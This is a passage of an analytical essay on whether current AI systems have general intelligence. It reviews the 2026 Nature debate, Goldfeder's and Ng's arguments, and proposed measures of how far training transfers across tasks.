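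The chess example shows that people play chess worse than computers, but not that they can learn only a narrow range of things. People did not evolve to play chess, yet they learn it, along with algebra, plumbing and the violin. A better example for Goldfeder and colleagues would be a useful task that has a clear pattern but that people cannot learn at all. They mention echolocation, which comes closer, though some of the difficulty comes from people's ears rather than their ability to learn.

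They also argue, without relying on what people are like, that a system with limited resources will do better at a task if it concentrates on it. They therefore doubt that an AI able to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. One test would be to give two systems the same amount of computing and train one only on proteins and the other on proteins and many other tasks. The specialist should do better on proteins if the tasks compete for resources, but the generalist could do better if they share useful structure. Even if the specialist won, the other system might still be general, just as a decathlete who loses a race to a sprinter is still the better all-round athlete.

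Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is very close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful. Much of their dispute with Hassabis is therefore about whether "general" means able to learn any computable task in principle, or able to learn a wide range of tasks with realistic resources.

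### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

The academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI has human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they rely on increasingly demanding kinds of evidence instead of one decisive test, because this is how people judge one another.

| Level of evidence | Examples | Do leading models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
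|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people meet it |

It is reasonable for a standard of general intelligence to demand no more of a machine than of a person. A shopkeeper can have general intelligence without having transformed physics. But the same achievement can be stronger evidence of general ability in one learner than in another. A person who wins a mathematics olympiad medal has probably not read millions of solved problems, while a language model may have. If it has, the medal is weaker evidence of how the model would do on something unfamiliar.

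This is close to the main objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They say that Chen and colleagues confuse success on particular tasks with general intelligence and have weakened the meaning of AGI. They also say that researchers introduced the term for systems that adapt flexibly and reliably to new conditions, and that current systems still fall short of this.

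Their evidence varies in strength. They cite medical studies in which models remained accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the cases. This is good evidence of the kind Pfungst collected, because a model that doesn't need the relevant information must be getting its answers from something else. In another experiment, models and people often gave news sources similar reliability ratings, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to remain confident. Comparing only the final ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal with less familiar sources.

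The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, along with reports that only a minority of firms have seen substantial returns. But the estimate is a forecast, and returns depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise their work, as well as on what AI can do. A very able new employee would produce little if the firm gave them no access to its files. Some of the studies the paper cites on how many workplace tasks AI can do are from 2023, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

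Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use pigeons to argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and succeeded with photographs they had never seen. They are right that this does not establish abstract reasoning. But pigeons that practised with 1,024 pictures could later judge whether two unfamiliar pictures were the same. Evidence from pigeons therefore does not always favour the narrow interpretation, and experimenters have to test how far each success extends.

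The two sides could agree about every experiment and still disagree about AGI, because some of their differences concern what the term requires.

| Disagreement | Evidence or meaning? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How well models cope with unfamiliar conditions | Evidence | Give models and people the same new cases |
| Whether general intelligence requires reliability in such conditions | Meaning | State the required standard before testing |
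| Whether a model recognises patterns or reasons about a problem | Evidence | Change incidental features and examine the mechanism |
| Whether the process matters if the performance is the same everywhere | Meaning | No experiment, because this is Block's question |

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical commentary on the original essay, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same. The second term now has associations that the first lacks. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that many people now use "AGI" for machines that surpass humans, or even for conscious machines. He notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. A person can therefore consistently accept that models have some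 general intelligence and deny that AGI has arrived.

### Training one task at a time

Part of the dispute depends on evidence about how much training on one task improves a model at others. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress is more piecemeal than most people realise. The first large language models learned about a very wide range of subjects from the public web. Once developers had used nearly all the open text, further improvement became harder. To make a model better at a particular programming language or a specialised area of finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of relevant text, remove poor and duplicate passages, and rewrite some of the rest.

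Teaching a model to act can take even more work. Developers who want it to use a web browser may build many "RL gyms", simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks with reinforcement learning. If each gym improved only the tasks practised in it, a leading model would resemble a dog that had taken a separate course for each of its many skills. It could do a great deal, but it would need another course for each new job.

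Ng accepts that models generalise to a limited degree, but says that people generalise much more widely despite having read far less text. He explains where developers spend their effort, but doesn't measure how far the benefits spread. Teaching skills one at a time doesn't rule out wider benefits, since schools teach subjects separately and learning algebra can still help with physics.

Evidence that the benefits spread must come from tasks the model did not practise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, points out that language models learn to predict the next word and can then do many things nobody directly trained them to do. He thinks language is special because predicting it requires so much knowledge of the world. However, the training text contains translations, proofs and computer programs, so a model may have had a lot of practice at tasks its developers never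 set.

Experiments with invented tasks avoid this problem. In the 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, practice at combining string functions roughly doubled a model's success on an arithmetic puzzle, while practice with single functions barely helped. The Othello network that Vafa and colleagues tested the same year also benefited on a new task, but only after some training on that task.

Sun and colleagues in 2025 and He and colleagues in 2026 found much smaller gains when the new problems required more than the practised skills. Together these experiments refute the claim that training never helps with other tasks, but they do not show that it helps with most of them. They also used fairly small models, so it remains uncertain how far gains from training spread in the leading ones.

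A developer could measure it directly. Start with two identical copies of a model, train one on programming, and give the other an equal amount of practice that shouldn't help, to allow for general habits such as checking an answer before giving it. Then test both on programming and on a range of distant tasks, such as reading contracts or planning a delivery route, and calculate

spread = extra gain on the untrained tasks / extra gain on the trained task.

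If the programming practice added 20 points in programming and 2 elsewhere, the spread would be 0.1. If it added 15 elsewhere, it would be 0.75. Repeated results near zero would support Ng's account of piecemeal progress, while high values on tasks that outsiders chose in advance would support the view that the model is acquiring a general ability. A high value only on closely related tasks, such as other programming languages, would support neither side's stronger claims.

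Another test is whether a model needs less practice to learn each new skill as it acquires more of them. If it needs much less each time, it has something like one of Harlow's learning sets, but across different kinds of task. The skills are simply accumulating if the hundredth practice environment takes as much work and as many examples as the tenth to produce the same improvement. Developers probably have some of the records needed to check this, although they would have to allow for the possibility that they taught the easiest skills first.

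### Generality as a matter of degree

If spread is a matter of degree, there may be no single point at which separate skills become general ability. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took a different view in their 2023 Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine they regard as the first true general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was extremely slow by later standards, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, and its successors only improved on what it could already do. On this view, language models were already general, and later ones are simply better.

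The comparison helps distinguish how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models did many things badly. Generality could still be a matter of degree, however. Engineers can prove that a computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody has a comparable proof that a language model can learn any task its users might give it.

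Two other researchers Musser interviewed were less satisfied with current systems. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading. Ben Goertzel, who had been using OpenAI's Astra, found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Both complaints are compatible with the claim that models can do a wide range of tasks, because a system could have range without much of the efficiency Bach wants or the originality Goertzel wants, and could have either of those without the other.

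*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to put degrees of intelligence on a single scale, comparing them to temperature. For a look-up table with m entries of b bits each, its "intelligence density" is

log₂ m / (m × b).

A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores 10 / 10,240, or about 0.001. A table with about a million entries of 20 bits handles a thousand times as many cases but scores about 0.000001. A version of Blockhead that stored a response to every possible 100-word conversation would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

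This distinguishes storing answers from working them out, but it doesn't measure breadth. Suppose we extend the formula to other programs by dividing log₂ of the number of cases by the program's length. An adding program 10,000 bits long that handles every pair of 50-digit numbers covers about 10¹⁰⁰ cases and scores about 0.03. If the same program also works for 5,000-digit numbers, its score rises to about 3.3, though it still can only add.

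A single figure is therefore less informative than a profile that shows how far success extends across each kind of change, such as a new place, command or job. A dog might obey "sit" in any room and for any handler, learn new commands quickly if they begin from a sit, and be very poor at following a scent. It would be very general across places, fairly general across commands and not at all general across jobs. A language model could likewise apply one method to sums of any length but fail when a contract has an unusual structure. A report can state both facts without having to call the system either general or a bundle of tricks.

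People still sometimes need a yes or no. An organisation that trains guide dogs has to decide which dogs are ready to work, so it will set a pass mark covering traffic, crowds and unfamiliar streets. The mark is partly a convention, and another organisation could reasonably set a stricter one. But whether a particular dog stops at an unfamiliar kerb is a fact, which the trainers can check by taking the dog to a new street.
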